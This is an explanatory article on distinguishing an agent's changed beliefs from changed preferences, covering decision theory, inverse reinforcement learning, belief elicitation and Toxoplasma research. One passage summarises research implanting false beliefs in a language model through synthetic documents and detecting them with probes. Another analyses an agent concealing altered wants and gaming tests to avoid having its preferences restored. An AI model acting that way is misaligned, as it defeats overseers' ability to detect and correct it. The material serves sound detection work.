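| I stay out | 2/7 | 0 | 3/7 | 0 |
| I go in | 5/7 | −7 | 4/7 | −17.5 |

Both descriptions give the same ranking of these propositions and of every combination of them, such as "I stay out or I find B". But the agent considers finding B more likely than staying out in the first description, and less likely in the second. Its probability of finding B if it goes in is 0.8 in the first and 0.5 in the second.

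To see how this works, multiply the probability P of each proposition by its desirability and call the result M. Like probabilities, these products add up over alternatives that exclude each other, and a proposition's desirability is M divided by P. Samet and Schmeidler (2019) describe Bolker's axioms as guaranteeing this kind of representation, a ratio of two measures. The second description comes from the first by the rule

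new P = 1.5 × P + 0.1 × M

new M = 2 × M

so the new probabilities contain some of the old desirability. Many other mixtures also preserve the ranking, provided that the new probabilities stay positive and add up to 1. The LessWrong post *probability is real and value is complex* discusses this freedom as a "rotation". If we draw each proposition as an arrow, with P along one axis and M along the other, the ranking depends only on the directions of the arrows, and we can turn the whole drawing a little without changing their order.

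*The Representation of Beliefs and Desires Within Decision Theory* (1997), a University of Chicago dissertation, treats this lack of uniqueness as a formal statement of the general problem that observed behaviour underdetermines the beliefs and desires we attribute to people. An observer at the door who fitted the first description before the adversary's visit and the second one afterwards would report that the agent had become less sure of finding B, even though nothing about the agent had changed. The observer would still detect a preference reversal, because both descriptions rank finding B below staying out.

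More information about the agent can remove this freedom. *Subjective naturalism in decision theory* mentions two conditions that make the probabilities unique: unbounded utility, and direct judgements about which of two propositions is more likely. In the example above, the rule multiplies each probability by 1.5 + 0.1 × desirability, which is negative for anything worse than −15. If the agent could imagine an outcome worth −16, the second description would be impossible, and if its desirabilities had no limit in either direction, no mixing of this kind would work. The second description also can't fit an agent that judges finding B more likely than staying out. But an observer who uses that judgement is relying on a reported belief as well as preferences.

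### Redescribing what the agent wants

The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker took the more radical approach of redefining the outcomes themselves. In "De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum" (1977), Latin for "there is no disputing about tastes", they proposed to explain behaviour without supposing that tastes change or differ between people. In their treatment of heroin, users want euphoria, and heroin is an ingredient for producing it. Consuming euphoria now means that producing the same amount later takes more heroin. If users still want almost as much euphoria, they take more and more heroin while their taste for euphoria stays the same. Similarly, people who bought jackets with shoulder pads in the 1980s wanted social distinction, and stopped buying them when shoulder pads no longer provided it.

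An observer could describe any preference alteration as a change in what things do for the agent, with its underlying tastes unchanged. For example, the observer could say that the agent at the door has always wanted calm, and that meeting B used to reduce its calm by 10 units. After the adversary slips the agent a drug, meeting B increases its calm by 1.25 units.

A model in which tastes can change includes fixed tastes as a special case, so it is at least as general as Stigler and Becker's fixed-taste approach, although they claimed that no other approach had "comparable generality and power". Their argument therefore has to rest on simplicity, and Bradley has replied that the hidden assumptions needed to keep tastes fixed may be just as ad hoc as the changes of taste they replace. Sometimes we also know something about what caused a change in behaviour. If preferences are states of the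 nervous system, it would be surprising if heroin, brain damage or growing up left all of them unchanged.

A more thorough version of the strategy describes outcomes so finely that every apparent change of taste becomes a response to information. Dietrich and List object that the agent would need beliefs and preferences about an enormous number of possibilities, which isn't psychologically plausible. The agent's changes of mind would also have to be ones that learning could produce. In Bayesian persuasion, the agent's possible later estimates must average out to its current one, so if some news could raise its estimate of B's value from −10 to 1.25, other news must have been able to push it below −10. The agent would also have no reason to avoid the news, since free and honest information never makes an expected-utility maximiser worse off by its own estimate. A realistic agent that pays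 for a lock to keep the adversary away evidently does not expect honest information.

Stigler and Becker's strategy remains a useful check on observers who explain every puzzling choice by a change in taste. But even if we describe everything in terms of calm, the two adversaries did different things, since one changed what B does to the agent and the other forged a note about where B is.

### When the planner is unknown

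All these results assume that the agent maximises expected utility. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They consider an observer who knows what the agent would do in every situation and tries to split this policy into a reward function and a planner. The planner includes false beliefs as well as biases, so it covers both P and G in the notation used earlier.

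For any policy and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy. One such planner ignores the reward function and always returns the observed policy. Watching the agent in more situations doesn't help, because the observer is already assumed to know what the agent does in every situation.

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function, and find that some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. In one, the agent wants nothing and its planner returns its policy. In another, the agent gets a reward of 1 for whatever it does, and greedily takes the action with the highest immediate reward. In a third, it gets −1 for whatever it does and always takes the worst action available.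 Every correct explanation has to reproduce the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy, and these three add only a few lines of code to it.

They also show that we can take any explanation of an agent's behaviour and reverse both the preferences and the planner. At the door, suppose B has a utility of 10 and the prize −5, so that entering is worth 7 and staying out is still worth 0. A planner that picks the act with the *lowest* expected utility then stays out. Reversing both parts adds almost nothing to the length of a program, so we can't use simplicity to decide between an agent that hates B and avoids it and an agent that loves B but always picks the act it values least.

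The length of a program depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that in a contrived language the right explanation could be the shortest. Their results apply to languages that can express operations like negation briefly. They argue less formally that the explanation most people would accept is complicated, because it would have to specify, for instance, why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

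People nevertheless judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that they can't have learned these assumptions from observation alone.

### Alice's call

The same act can fit opposite preferences, even when the agent is perfectly rational. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, kings over tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice can call or fold, either of which ends the hand, and she calls.

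She may call because she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may call because she wants Bob, hopes to flatter him by letting him win big, and has concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. Suppose folding is worth 0. If she wants the money, winning is worth 1 and losing −1, so with a 95% chance of winning, calling is worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. If she wants Bob, winning is worth −1 and losing 1, so with a 5% chance of winning, calling is worth −0.05 + 0.95 = 0.9. Reversing both her belief and her want leaves the value of calling unchanged.

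Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an observer could look at the procedure Alice follows. One possible program for her estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. Another estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. But the observer has to be confident that a variable labelled as the chance of winning really represents that, which is hard to establish for a brain. They also note that we could look at how a real Alice plays when she knows Bob's hand, though we would still be relying on many assumptions about how people behave.

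### Why it helps if the planner stayed the same

To learn what an adversary changed, an observer can compare the agent before and after the change. This is easier than explaining the agent from scratch if the planner G stayed the same.

Suppose an agent refused the guide's contract last week and accepts it today. A constant planner, which ignores beliefs and utilities, can't explain the change because it would have returned the same policy both times. The perverse planner, which minimises expected utility, can explain it, but only if the utility of B fell from 10 to −1.25. B crosses the baseline on this account too, in the opposite direction, and no change in beliefs about the room would have been enough to explain the switch. So the observer can tell that a preference reversed, but not in which direction. Being sure of one thing the agent wants is enough to find the direction. If we know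 that the agent likes the prize and see it choose the prize over nothing, its planner isn't perverse.

Constant biases also do less harm. Suppose the agent gives double weight to anything bad. An observer who assumes the agent is rational would then mistake a utility of −5 for B for −10. If the adversary raises B's utility to 1.25, the observer overestimates the change but correctly infers that it crossed the baseline.

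Assuming that the planner stays constant doesn't always settle which of the two happened. The greedy planner that rewards the agent for whatever it does can also stay constant, and on that account the forged note gave the agent a new taste for entering. The observer can exclude this explanation only by assuming that the agent cares about outcomes rather than the acts themselves. A strange but constant planner could also respond to new beliefs as normal planners respond to new wants. The best protection is to have watched the agent before the adversary arrived, and to know how it reacts to evidence and to outcomes it is sure of. If the adversary may have replaced the planner, as in an override, the observer can't use any reasoning that assumes a constant planner.

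### Wants first, then beliefs

Alice's play when she can see Bob's cards is informative because uncertainty about the cards no longer affects her choice. In 2016, the economist Jay Lu developed a method that uses such choices to find an agent's utilities, then uses the utilities to find its beliefs. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) adapts this method.

The observer first asks the agent to choose between outcomes, and lotteries over outcomes, that don't depend on what is behind the door. These choices determine the agent's utilities except for the zero and unit of the scale. Next, the observer offers a choice between entering and a lottery that gives the prize with probability t and B otherwise. To the agent, entering is also a lottery between the prize and B, with probabilities given by its own beliefs. If it prefers the prize to B, it enters when t is below its probability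 for the prize and takes the lottery when t is above that probability.

| | Chance of the prize that makes a lottery as good as staying out | Chance of the prize that makes a lottery as good as entering |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 2/3 | 0.2 |
| Forged note | 2/3 | 0.8 |
| B raised to −1 | 1/6 | 0.2 |
| B raised to 1.25 | none (B for certain is already better) | 0.2 |

The preference alterations change only the first number, and the forged note changes only the second. The method can therefore detect a weakened aversion, which the guide's contract could not.

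It also works when the agent's beliefs vary with information that the observer can't see. Suppose the agent hears a rumour every morning that leaves its probability for the prize at 0.1 on half the days and 0.3 on the others. If offered the lottery every day, the agent would always enter if t were below 0.1, enter half the time if t were between 0.1 and 0.3, and never enter if t were higher. The observer can infer how the agent's beliefs are distributed from how often it enters at each value of t. When there are more than two states, the observer has to vary the bets as well as t, but Cheung and Wang prove that choices between two options at a time are enough.

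The result can also be used to separate two other hidden causes. A physician may leave an experimental treatment off her list because she knows too little to use it well, or because she fears that someone will later ask why she didn't choose it. Her preferences between lists don't always reveal how much each reason matters. Her choices from the lists show what she knows, and combined with her preferences between lists, they also determine how strongly she fears criticism.

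The method assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, accepts the stated chances of the lotteries, and doesn't change its beliefs because of the questions. The observer also needs enough repeated choices to estimate frequencies. Most importantly, B and the prize must have the same utility whatever is behind the door. The agent with a probability of 0.2 for B and rescaled utilities would answer every question as the original agent does, and the observer would wrongly record its probability as 0.8.

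Tsakas has devised a partial check on that last assumption. Suppose the observer asks the agent how likely B is to be there and rewards accuracy with a better chance of winning a fixed sum of money. The rescaled agent believes the probability is 0.2 but reports 0.8, because the money is worth much more to it when B is there. The observer then needs an action that would clearly make B more likely to be there, such as leaving out food that B likes, and offers the agent a choice of two coin tosses. The first gives the agent both the money and the food for B, or neither. The second gives it only the money or only the food. An agent that values money equally whether or not B is there is indifferent. The rescaled agent prefers the first toss, because the food makes B more likely to be there and B's presence makes the money more valuable. This preference shows that the reported probability was too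 high, but not by how much.

### Watching the agent in two environments

Researchers use *inverse reinforcement learning* to try to recover an agent's reward function from its behaviour over time in a Markov decision process. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) survey this field and its counterpart in economics. They explain that behaviour in a single environment doesn't determine the rewards, even if the agent is rational and understands the environment. For example, setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it always fits the behaviour perfectly, but adds no information beyond the behaviour itself.

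Behaviour can be hard to interpret because an action may be attractive in itself or because of where it leads. Suppose B is certain to be in the room, the room has a back door to a garden, and the agent makes some mistakes but makes costly ones less often, so that the logarithm of its odds of going in equals the value of going in minus the value of staying out. If it goes in 88% of the time, going in is worth about 2 more than staying out. The agent might value B at 1.25 and the garden at 0.75, or B at −10 and the garden at 12. If somebody bricks up the back door, an agent with the first set of values still goes in 78% of the time, while one with the second goes in about once in 22,000 times.

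Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved the general result. With one environment, the observer can assign any long-run value v(s) to each state s, and exactly one reward function will then fit the observed policy π:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Here λ measures how random the agent's choices are, γ again discounts later rewards, and T is the transition function. The behaviour therefore leaves one number per state undetermined. But if the observer sees behaviour under the same reward function in two environments that differ enough in T or γ, at most one reward function fits both, apart from a constant added to every reward. The constant doesn't matter because it doesn't change B relative to the baseline.

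Two environments differ "enough" when, roughly, no change in the values of states could imitate a change in rewards in both at once. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a necessary and sufficient condition. If the environments are too similar, small errors in estimating the policies can cause large errors in the inferred rewards. An experimenter who can design environments freely needs only a small number of them, according to *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). But to find out what an adversary did, the observer would need one set of suitable environments before the adversary's visit and another after it, because the reward function has to stay the same within each set.

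Cao and colleagues also assume that the observer knows the agent's planner, including λ, and that the agent knows how its actions affect the world. Economists call the assumption that people's beliefs match the real probabilities *rational expectations*. It makes wants much easier to infer, but it assumes that nobody has deceived the agent. Suppose an observer at the door knows that the real probability of B is 0.8 and assumes that the agent knows it too. The agent that read the forged note behaves as though entering were worth 2. The observer solves

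0.8 × u(B) + 0.2 × 5 = 2

and gets u(B) = 1.25, which makes the deceived agent look exactly like the one whose preference the adversary reversed.

Assuming an agent's preferences are known leads to the opposite mistake. Rawat and Rust cite research on professional tennis players that assumed a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, then inferred the players' beliefs about where to serve. This seems reasonable for tennis. In the door example, an observer who kept the utilities at −10 and 5 would infer that the agent with the reversed preference now gave B a probability of only 0.2, and would suspect a forged note.

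Observing the agent in two environments provides some warning that an assumption is wrong, because Cao and colleagues' theorem allows for the possibility that no reward function fits the behaviour in both. The observer may well find this if the agent has a false belief about one of the environments, but would still have to work out which assumption was wrong.

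## Which tests separate a changed want from a changed belief?

Few observers can test an agent with all the lotteries or redesigned environments that full identification needs. Usually they have one agent that has started doing what it used to refuse, and time for a few questions. They can offer it B for certain, or by a route that doesn't involve the door. They can tell it the true odds and see whether it still goes in. They can also ask what it would pay to look behind the door first, or pay it for an accurate estimate of how likely B is.

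The table shows how four agents respond to all of these except the last. Each pair of numbers gives the agent's probability and utility for B. The unrelated route is a dice throw, in plain view, that gives B with probability 0.8 and the prize with probability 0.2.

| Agent | At the door | B for certain | The dice | After hearing the true odds | Most it would pay for a look |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
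| Original (0.8, −10) | stays out | refuses | refuses | stays out | 1 |
| Deceived (0.2, −10) | enters | refuses | refuses | leaves | 2 |
| Weakened aversion (0.8, −1) | enters | refuses | accepts | still enters | 0.8 |
| Reversed preference (0.8, 1.25) | enters | accepts | accepts | still enters | 0 |

A single yes-or-no test has only two results, so it can't distinguish four agents. An agent that heads for the door is not the original one, and two tests can distinguish the other three. The first offers the agent B for certain, and the second tells it the odds. If the agent accepts B, its preference has reversed. If it refuses B and leaves after hearing the odds, it was deceived. If it refuses B and still enters after hearing the odds, its aversion has weakened.

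An observer who hasn't seen the agent at the door can also tell the four agents apart with two questions. The first is whether the agent would rather go in than take a payment worth 1 to stay away. The deceived agent and the agent with the reversed preference say yes, because both value entering at 2. The second is whether the agent would go in, with no payment on offer, once it knew that the probability of B was 0.8. The agents with the weakened aversion and the reversed preference say yes, so each of the four gives a different pair of answers. The observer has to ask about the payment before disclosing the probability, because the agent can't unlearn it.

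### Offering B elsewhere

The observer offers the agent B for certain, with no alternative except walking away. Like the guide's contract, this test detects a reversed preference but not a weakened aversion, and it works only if the agent believes the offer.

This test is again most likely to fail because someone has lied to the agent about B itself, for example by saying that B is painless. Before making the offer, the observer should therefore describe B's effects to the agent and check that it agrees with the description.

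The dice give the agent the same odds as the door but don't require it to change its mind about the door. The deceived agent values the throw at −7 and refuses, while the agents with altered preferences value it at 0.2 and 2 and accept. The test fails if the adversary made the agent like B only in that one room, because the agent will then refuse the dice and look deceived.

A probability of 0.8 is also a poor choice for detecting a weakened aversion, so an observer who controls the odds shouldn't simply copy those of the door. At 0.8, the agent with the weakened aversion values the dice at only 0.2. If it makes mistakes in the same way as in the earlier example of the room with a garden, it accepts them only 55% of the time. If the observer tosses a fair coin instead, this agent values the toss at 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 5 = 2 and accepts 88% of the time, while the deceived agent values it at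 −2.5 and accepts about 8% of the time.

### Telling the agent the odds

In the disclosure test, before the agent opens the door, the observer tells it that B is in the room four times in five and gives it evidence it can check. The observer should disclose the odds rather than what is actually in the room, because an agent with a weakened aversion also turns back when it sees B.

The test assumes that the agent believes the correction, which is where it is most likely to fail. Psychologists have studied this problem with a story about a warehouse fire. Participants read that carelessly stored flammable liquids caused the fire, and some later read that this was wrong. When asked what could have caused the explosions, those who read the correction often still mention the liquids, even though they remember the details of the story. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the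 effectiveness of a given correction?* (2022) explains that a correction usually makes people rely less on the false information, but often still more than people who never read the false information. Psychologists call this the *continued influence effect*. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* (2026) reports that it affects decisions as well as memory and reasoning. *Fluid intelligence but not need for cognition is associated with attitude change* (2024) describes fairly stable differences between people in how much they keep relying on what they now know to be false.

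The test at the door can work even if the correction is incomplete. The deceived agent leaves once its probability for B rises above one third, which is less than a quarter of the way from 0.2 to 0.8, so the test fails only if the correction has very little effect.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, false beliefs, such as that cakes bake best at 450 °F rather than the usual 350 °F. They trained it on 40,000 invented documents, including news articles and textbooks, that treated the falsehood as common knowledge, along with 40,000 ordinary web pages. For comparison, they tried stating the falsehood in the model's instructions and editing the parts of the model that store particular facts.

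A model that had only read the falsehood in its instructions used it in related tasks but often dropped it when challenged. The model trained on documents mostly kept it, even when the researchers said that its training had included something false and told it to reason from first principles. It also kept the falsehood through four rounds of debate with another model, and sometimes tried to persuade its opponent. Longer reasoning made almost no difference in a separate test on the model Qwen3-32B. Only falsehoods that contradicted basic knowledge were fragile. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as the error in a text it was asked to criticise.

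If an adversary had trained the agent at the door in this way, the agent would hear the true odds, reject them and go in. The observer would wrongly conclude that the agent's aversion had weakened. The observer could correct this mistake by offering the dice, which the agent would refuse because it would have no false belief about them.

Slocum and colleagues also tested beliefs indirectly, for instance by asking for an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. At the door, the observer could similarly ask the agent how many of the next hundred visitors will need rescuing. A deceived agent should say about 20, while an agent that still has its old beliefs should say about 80.

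If the agent is a language model, an observer can also examine its internal activity with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that predicts whether the model treats a statement as true. Ordinary probes classified most of the false beliefs as true, including those that came only from instructions and that the model dropped when challenged. Slocum and colleagues then trained stricter probes on a smaller model to separate implanted falsehoods from truths. These probes detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including all those about events too recent to be in the model's original training data. Even when a probe detects a falsehood, that doesn't prove the model disbelieves it, because the probe may have picked up some other trace of the training.

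### The price of a look

The observer can offer to sell the agent a look through a window before it decides, and raise the price until the agent declines. The most the agent should pay is the *value of information*, which is how much better it expects to do if it looks first.

The deceived agent plans to go in and thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a look would save it from a loss of 10, so a look is worth up to 0.2 × 10 = 2 to it. For the agent with the weakened aversion, a look is worth up to 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. A look is worth nothing to the agent with the reversed preference, because it would go in whatever it saw. For the original agent, a look is worth 1, the same as the perfectly accurate test is worth to it.

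The four prices differ, so in this example the price alone is enough to tell the agents apart. But for an agent that plans to go in, the price is a probability multiplied by a utility, so different pairs can give the same price. For example, if the adversary changed both an agent's beliefs and its wants, to (0.5, −4), that agent would also pay 2.

A high price is still good evidence of a changed belief. A look can't be worth more than the prize multiplied by the chance that the prize is there. So an agent that pays v for a look must have

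P(B) ≤ 1 − v/5

and one that pays more than 1 must now give B a probability below 0.8, whatever has happened to its utility for B. This assumes that the prize is still worth 5, that the agent expects the look to be accurate, and that it isn't paying out of curiosity.

A low price is much weaker evidence, because a deceived agent that is confident in its belief also has little reason to check. If the forged note had lowered the agent's probability of B to 0.01, the deceived agent would pay only 0.1, which is hard to distinguish from the 0 that an agent with a reversed preference would pay.

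Prices are also noisy, so an observer who compares an agent's past choices with the prices it gives now may see a change that never happened. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) shows that random error alone can make people's choices disagree with their stated valuations, even when their preferences stay the same. Across 424 experiments that collected both choices and valuations from the same people, choices looked largely consistent with stable preferences once the analysis accounted for the population's average preference. The observer should therefore ask the same kind of question before and after the suspected change.

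### Paying for honest probabilities

A more direct way to detect deception is to ask the agent how likely B is. To give it a reason to answer carefully, the observer can use a *proper scoring rule*, a scale of payments under which honesty pays best on average. In the popular quadratic version, an agent that reports a probability of q for B receives

1 − (1 − q)² if B is there, and 1 − q² if it isn't

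An agent that believes the probability is 0.8 expects to earn 0.84 by reporting 0.8 and 0.75 by reporting 0.5. The deceived agent should report 0.2, and the other three should report 0.8.

This works if the agent maximises its average earnings. Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, tested what happens when people don't do this, with 301 people in Burkina Faso. They used 30 events that depended on a throw of two ten-sided dice, so they could compare every report with the true probability. People's reports were too close to one half, as the theory predicts for anyone who dislikes risk, since a report of one half pays the same whatever happens. Multiplying the payments by ten made the bias worse. Hypothetical payments made the reports less biased but noisier.

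Some participants also received a bonus if the event happened, and they reported lower probabilities for the likelier events. They already stood to gain if the event happened, so they used their report to insure against its not happening. When participants could also bet on the event, they bet heavily on likely events and again reported lower probabilities.

An agent that is about to walk through the door has a stake of this kind. Suppose money is worth four times as much to it if it has just met B, perhaps because it will need medical treatment. The deceived agent's best report is then

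(0.2 × 4) / (0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.5

instead of 0.2. The agent with the weakened aversion would report about 0.94. Before the adversary came, it was staying out and had no such stake, so it reported 0.8. An observer would therefore record a change of belief when only a want had changed.

The simplest way to keep an agent's wants from distorting a measurement of its belief about an event B is to make sure, before asking, that it has nothing to gain or lose from B beyond the test's own payments. Kadane and colleagues, in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (1999, first published in 1988), call this the *no-stakes condition*. Under this condition, the observer can find the agent's probability for B, even if the agent dislikes risk, by offering it a choice between a bet on B and a lottery with known chances. Scoring rules still distort the answer unless the payments are very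 small.

Some stakes are hard to remove, and they needn't involve money. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* gives the example of someone who thinks she has a 60% chance of finishing in the top half on a task but would rather bet on herself than on an event with a known 70% chance. Armantier and Treich cite a proof by Edi Karni and Zvi Safra that methods based on how people trade off payments between events can't guarantee unbiased answers if the observer can't see the stakes. This holds even if the observer knows the person's utility function and can run several experiments.

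### Habits and hidden wants

Suppose the agent has gone in a hundred times because of the forged note, and now turns the handle without thinking. It would go in even after hearing the true odds, but it has no habit of accepting B in other ways, so it would refuse B if it were certain. We would expect the same from an agent with a weakened aversion and from a deceived agent that didn't believe the correction. The dice (or better, the coin) can again help, because only the agent with the weakened aversion should accept them. Researchers detect habits in laboratory animals by changing the value of an outcome and seeing whether the animals' behaviour changes with it.

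An agent may also hide what it wants. If the observer would restore the agent's old preference on discovering a reversal, the agent has a reason to fail the test. Taking B for certain is worth 1.25 units to it, but if its old preference were restored, it would lose the 2 units it expects from going through the door. It will refuse B if it thinks accepting has more than a 5/8 chance (1.25/2) of leading to restoration. If it expects to visit ten such doors, a chance above 1/16 is enough.

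To pass for a deceived agent, the agent would also have to leave on hearing the odds, losing 2 units, and give up more for a look it doesn't need. These losses add up over a long series of tests, but an agent that expects the tests to end may accept them. The observer will usually learn more from choices that the agent doesn't recognise as tests.

### Combining imperfect tests

Every test can fail, so it's better to treat the results as evidence than to accept the table's answer as certain. Suppose an agent has entered, and the observer knows that the adversary either deceived it, weakened its aversion or reversed its preference. The agent refuses B when it is offered for certain, but still enters after hearing the correct odds. The error rates in this example are invented: a 30% chance that a deceived agent will ignore the correction, and a 10% chance that an agent with a reversed preference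 will refuse B.

| | Chance of refusing B for certain | Chance of still entering after disclosure | Chance of both | Probability if all three were equally likely at first | Probability if deception was 60% likely at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceived | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.285 | 26% | 51% |
| Weakened aversion | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.720 | 65% | 43% |
| Reversed preference | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 | 9% | 6% |

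By Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies the chance of both results under each explanation by that explanation's initial probability, then scales the three products so that they add up to 1. If the explanations started out equally likely, a weakened aversion is now the most likely. But lying is often easier than rewriting someone's preferences, so the observer might start with 60% for deception and 20% for each of the others. In that case, deception is still slightly more likely than a weakened aversion, even though the results are the ones the first table gives for a weakened aversion.

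The calculation assumes that the tests fail independently. Repeating the disclosure violates this assumption, because an agent that ignored the first correction will probably ignore the second for the same reason. A better follow-up is a test with a different weakness, such as offering a look at a price of 1.5. Suppose a deceived agent accepts this offer 80% of the time, an agent with a weakened aversion 10% of the time, and one with a reversed preference 2% of the time. With equal starting chances, the probability of deception rises from 26% to about 76% if the agent buys the look.

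Concealment is the hardest problem for this method. An agent that hides its wants can skew every test toward the same wrong answer, and an observer who treats the results as independent will become more confident in that answer with each test.

### When the observer can only watch

An observer who has only a record of an agent's actions may think its preferences changed when it only received news. In *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (2025), de Oliveira and Lamba work out when news could fully explain the agent's change of course. Their observer knows the agent's utilities but nothing about its information, and asks whether any initial beliefs and any series of news could have made the agent's actions optimal.

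In one example, a chief executive can invest in a project in two rounds, each costing 1. If she completes both, the project returns 4 in good conditions and nothing in bad ones. She pays for the first round and then pulls out, losing 1. Her choice looks incompetent because not investing would have been better whatever the conditions, but it makes sense if she heard good news before the first round and bad news before the second.

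Other choices can't be justified by any information the agent might have had. Suppose a firm can bet on one of two technologies, earning 5 if it picks the better one and 3 if it doesn't. It can also wait, but this multiplies either payoff by a factor δ below 1. If it tosses a coin now, it earns 4 on average, whichever technology is better. If it waits, it earns at most 5δ. So no information can justify waiting if δ is below 4/5. De Oliveira and Lamba prove that a similar argument exists for every series of actions that no information can justify. There is always a single rule for changing the agent's actions that would raise its payoff from that series, whatever the facts turn out to be, and would never lower its payoff from any other series. At each step, the rule can depend only on the agent's actions so far, not later ones.

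By the same reasoning, an observer can test the agent by the fee it pays to enter the room. Suppose it pays 6. Under its old utilities it could gain at most 5, so no lie about which of the two outcomes is in the room can explain the payment. If the prize is still worth 5, B must now be worth at least 6. The observer doesn't need to know the agent's beliefs to conclude this, but would miss a smaller reversal. If B is worth 1.25, the agent won't pay more than 2 to enter, and a deceived agent might pay that too.

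With records of many agents, the observer can also use the share who reverse course. At most two thirds of the executives can rationally invest and then pull out, because pulling out loses 1 and completing the project gains at most 2. If a larger share pulled out, the executives would do better on average by never investing. This limit assumes that they receive independent news. If an adversary sends them all the same false good news, they may all invest and then all pull out when they learn the truth, without any change in what they want.

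Caplin and Martin (2011), in *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception*, assume that the observer also knows what each choice led to. The observer looks at all the occasions when the agent chose a particular action, and checks whether it would have done better on average by taking some other action every time. If the agent still has its original utilities, B should be behind at most a third of the doors it enters and at least a third of those it refuses. An agent fails this test if B is behind four in five of the doors it enters, because by those utilities it averages −7 and would do better to stay out every time.

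The test can also prevent false alarms. In an example adapted from Caplin and Martin, one of two boxes holds a better prize than the other, and it is equally likely to be the left or the right box. Somebody picks the left box 90% of the time when the better prize is there, and 70% of the time when it isn't. They therefore get the better prize 90% of the time when it is on the left but only 30% of the time when it is on the right, which looks like a reversed preference. But the better prize was in 56% of the left boxes they picked and 75% of the right ones, so they wouldn't have won it more often by switching sides every time. They may have preferred the better prize all along and had trouble seeing where it was.

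Failing the test doesn't show whether an agent's wants or beliefs changed, because Caplin and Martin assume rational expectations. They justify this by supposing that people have learned from experience, so an observer can watch how the agent's choices change as it gains experience. Suppose a deceived agent thinks there is a 1-in-20 chance that somebody plants the notes, in which case B would be behind four doors in five instead of one in five. After meeting B behind the first two doors, it raises that chance to 16/35, or about 46%. It then puts the chance of B behind the next door at about 47% and stops going in. An agent with altered preferences keeps going in. This is a slow version of the disclosure test, and it fails in the same way if the agent clings to its false belief.

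### Was the change deliberate?

People's tastes change with age, illness and the company they keep, so a new want doesn't prove that an adversary caused it. The observer can ask whether the new want depends on what the suspected adversary wanted. If someone who profits from outcome B made the agent want B, we would expect the agent to want another outcome, C, if that person had profited from C instead.

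Since the observer can't rerun the past, they can compare similar agents who met adversaries with different aims. Suppose a deliberate change produces a want that suits the adversary 80% of the time, and an accidental change of taste does so 10% of the time. Finding one agent whose new want suits its adversary then multiplies the odds of a deliberate change by eight, which raises a starting probability of 5% to about 30%. Finding a second such agent, whose adversary had a different aim, raises it to about 77%.

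An adversary can defeat this comparison by making the agent want whatever the adversary recommends. Adversaries with very different aims could all find such an agent useful, so its new want would be the same whoever was responsible. The observer could detect this want by recommending C to the agent in the adversary's name. If the agent then pursues C, it probably wanted B only because it wanted to comply.

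A more ordinary complication is that wants can change as a side effect. People who live near a coffee shop may come to like coffee, and those near a tea shop tea, without either owner trying to change anyone's tastes. Their wants match the sellers' aims only because people tend to like what they often drink. To show intent, the observer needs evidence that the seller adjusted its actions based on how they affected customers' tastes, for example by trying another method when the first one didn't work.

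The size of the change can provide such evidence. Agents that expect B with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95 start going in when their utility for B rises above −5, −1.25 and −0.26 respectively. If the observer finds that these utilities are now −4.9, −1.2 and −0.2, each has changed by just enough to make that agent go in. An accidental change would be unlikely to end so close to the threshold in all three agents.

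## What have experiments on animals shown?

*Toxoplasma gondii* is a single-celled parasite that can infect almost any warm-blooded animal but reproduces sexually only in the gut of a cat. It forms cysts in the brains of rats and mice, and infects a cat when the cat eats one of them. Healthy rodents avoid the smell of cats from the first time they encounter it. Infected ones often stop avoiding it, and some approach it, which researchers call "fatal attraction".

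Natural selection takes the place of a deliberate adversary here. If some parasites happen to make their hosts less wary of cats, more of them reach a cat and reproduce, and the trait can spread. Whether this happens in the wild is less certain. Vyas (2015), in *Mechanisms of Host Behavioral Change in Toxoplasma gondii Rodent Association*, pointed out that nobody yet knew whether cats catch infected rodents more often than healthy ones. Latifi and Flegr's *Beyond Latency* (2025), a review of thirty years of research, cites a recent study that found higher infection rates in mammals hunted by cats, though sick animals may simply be easier to catch.

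### What could explain the lost fear?

Suppose an infected rodent can enter a place that smells of cat or a similar place that doesn't. If it enters the one that smells of cat, it may have come to like the smell, or only to dislike it less. It may have become less afraid of everything. Or it may no longer notice the smell, in which case the infection has changed its perception rather than its preferences. These explanations predict different results.

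| Explanation | Cat urine | Smell of other predators | Finding food by smell |
|---|---|---|---|
| New liking for cat odour | prefers it to a neutral smell | still avoids it | normal |
| Weaker dislike of cat odour | avoids it less | still avoids it | normal |
| General loss of fear | avoids it less | avoids it less | normal |
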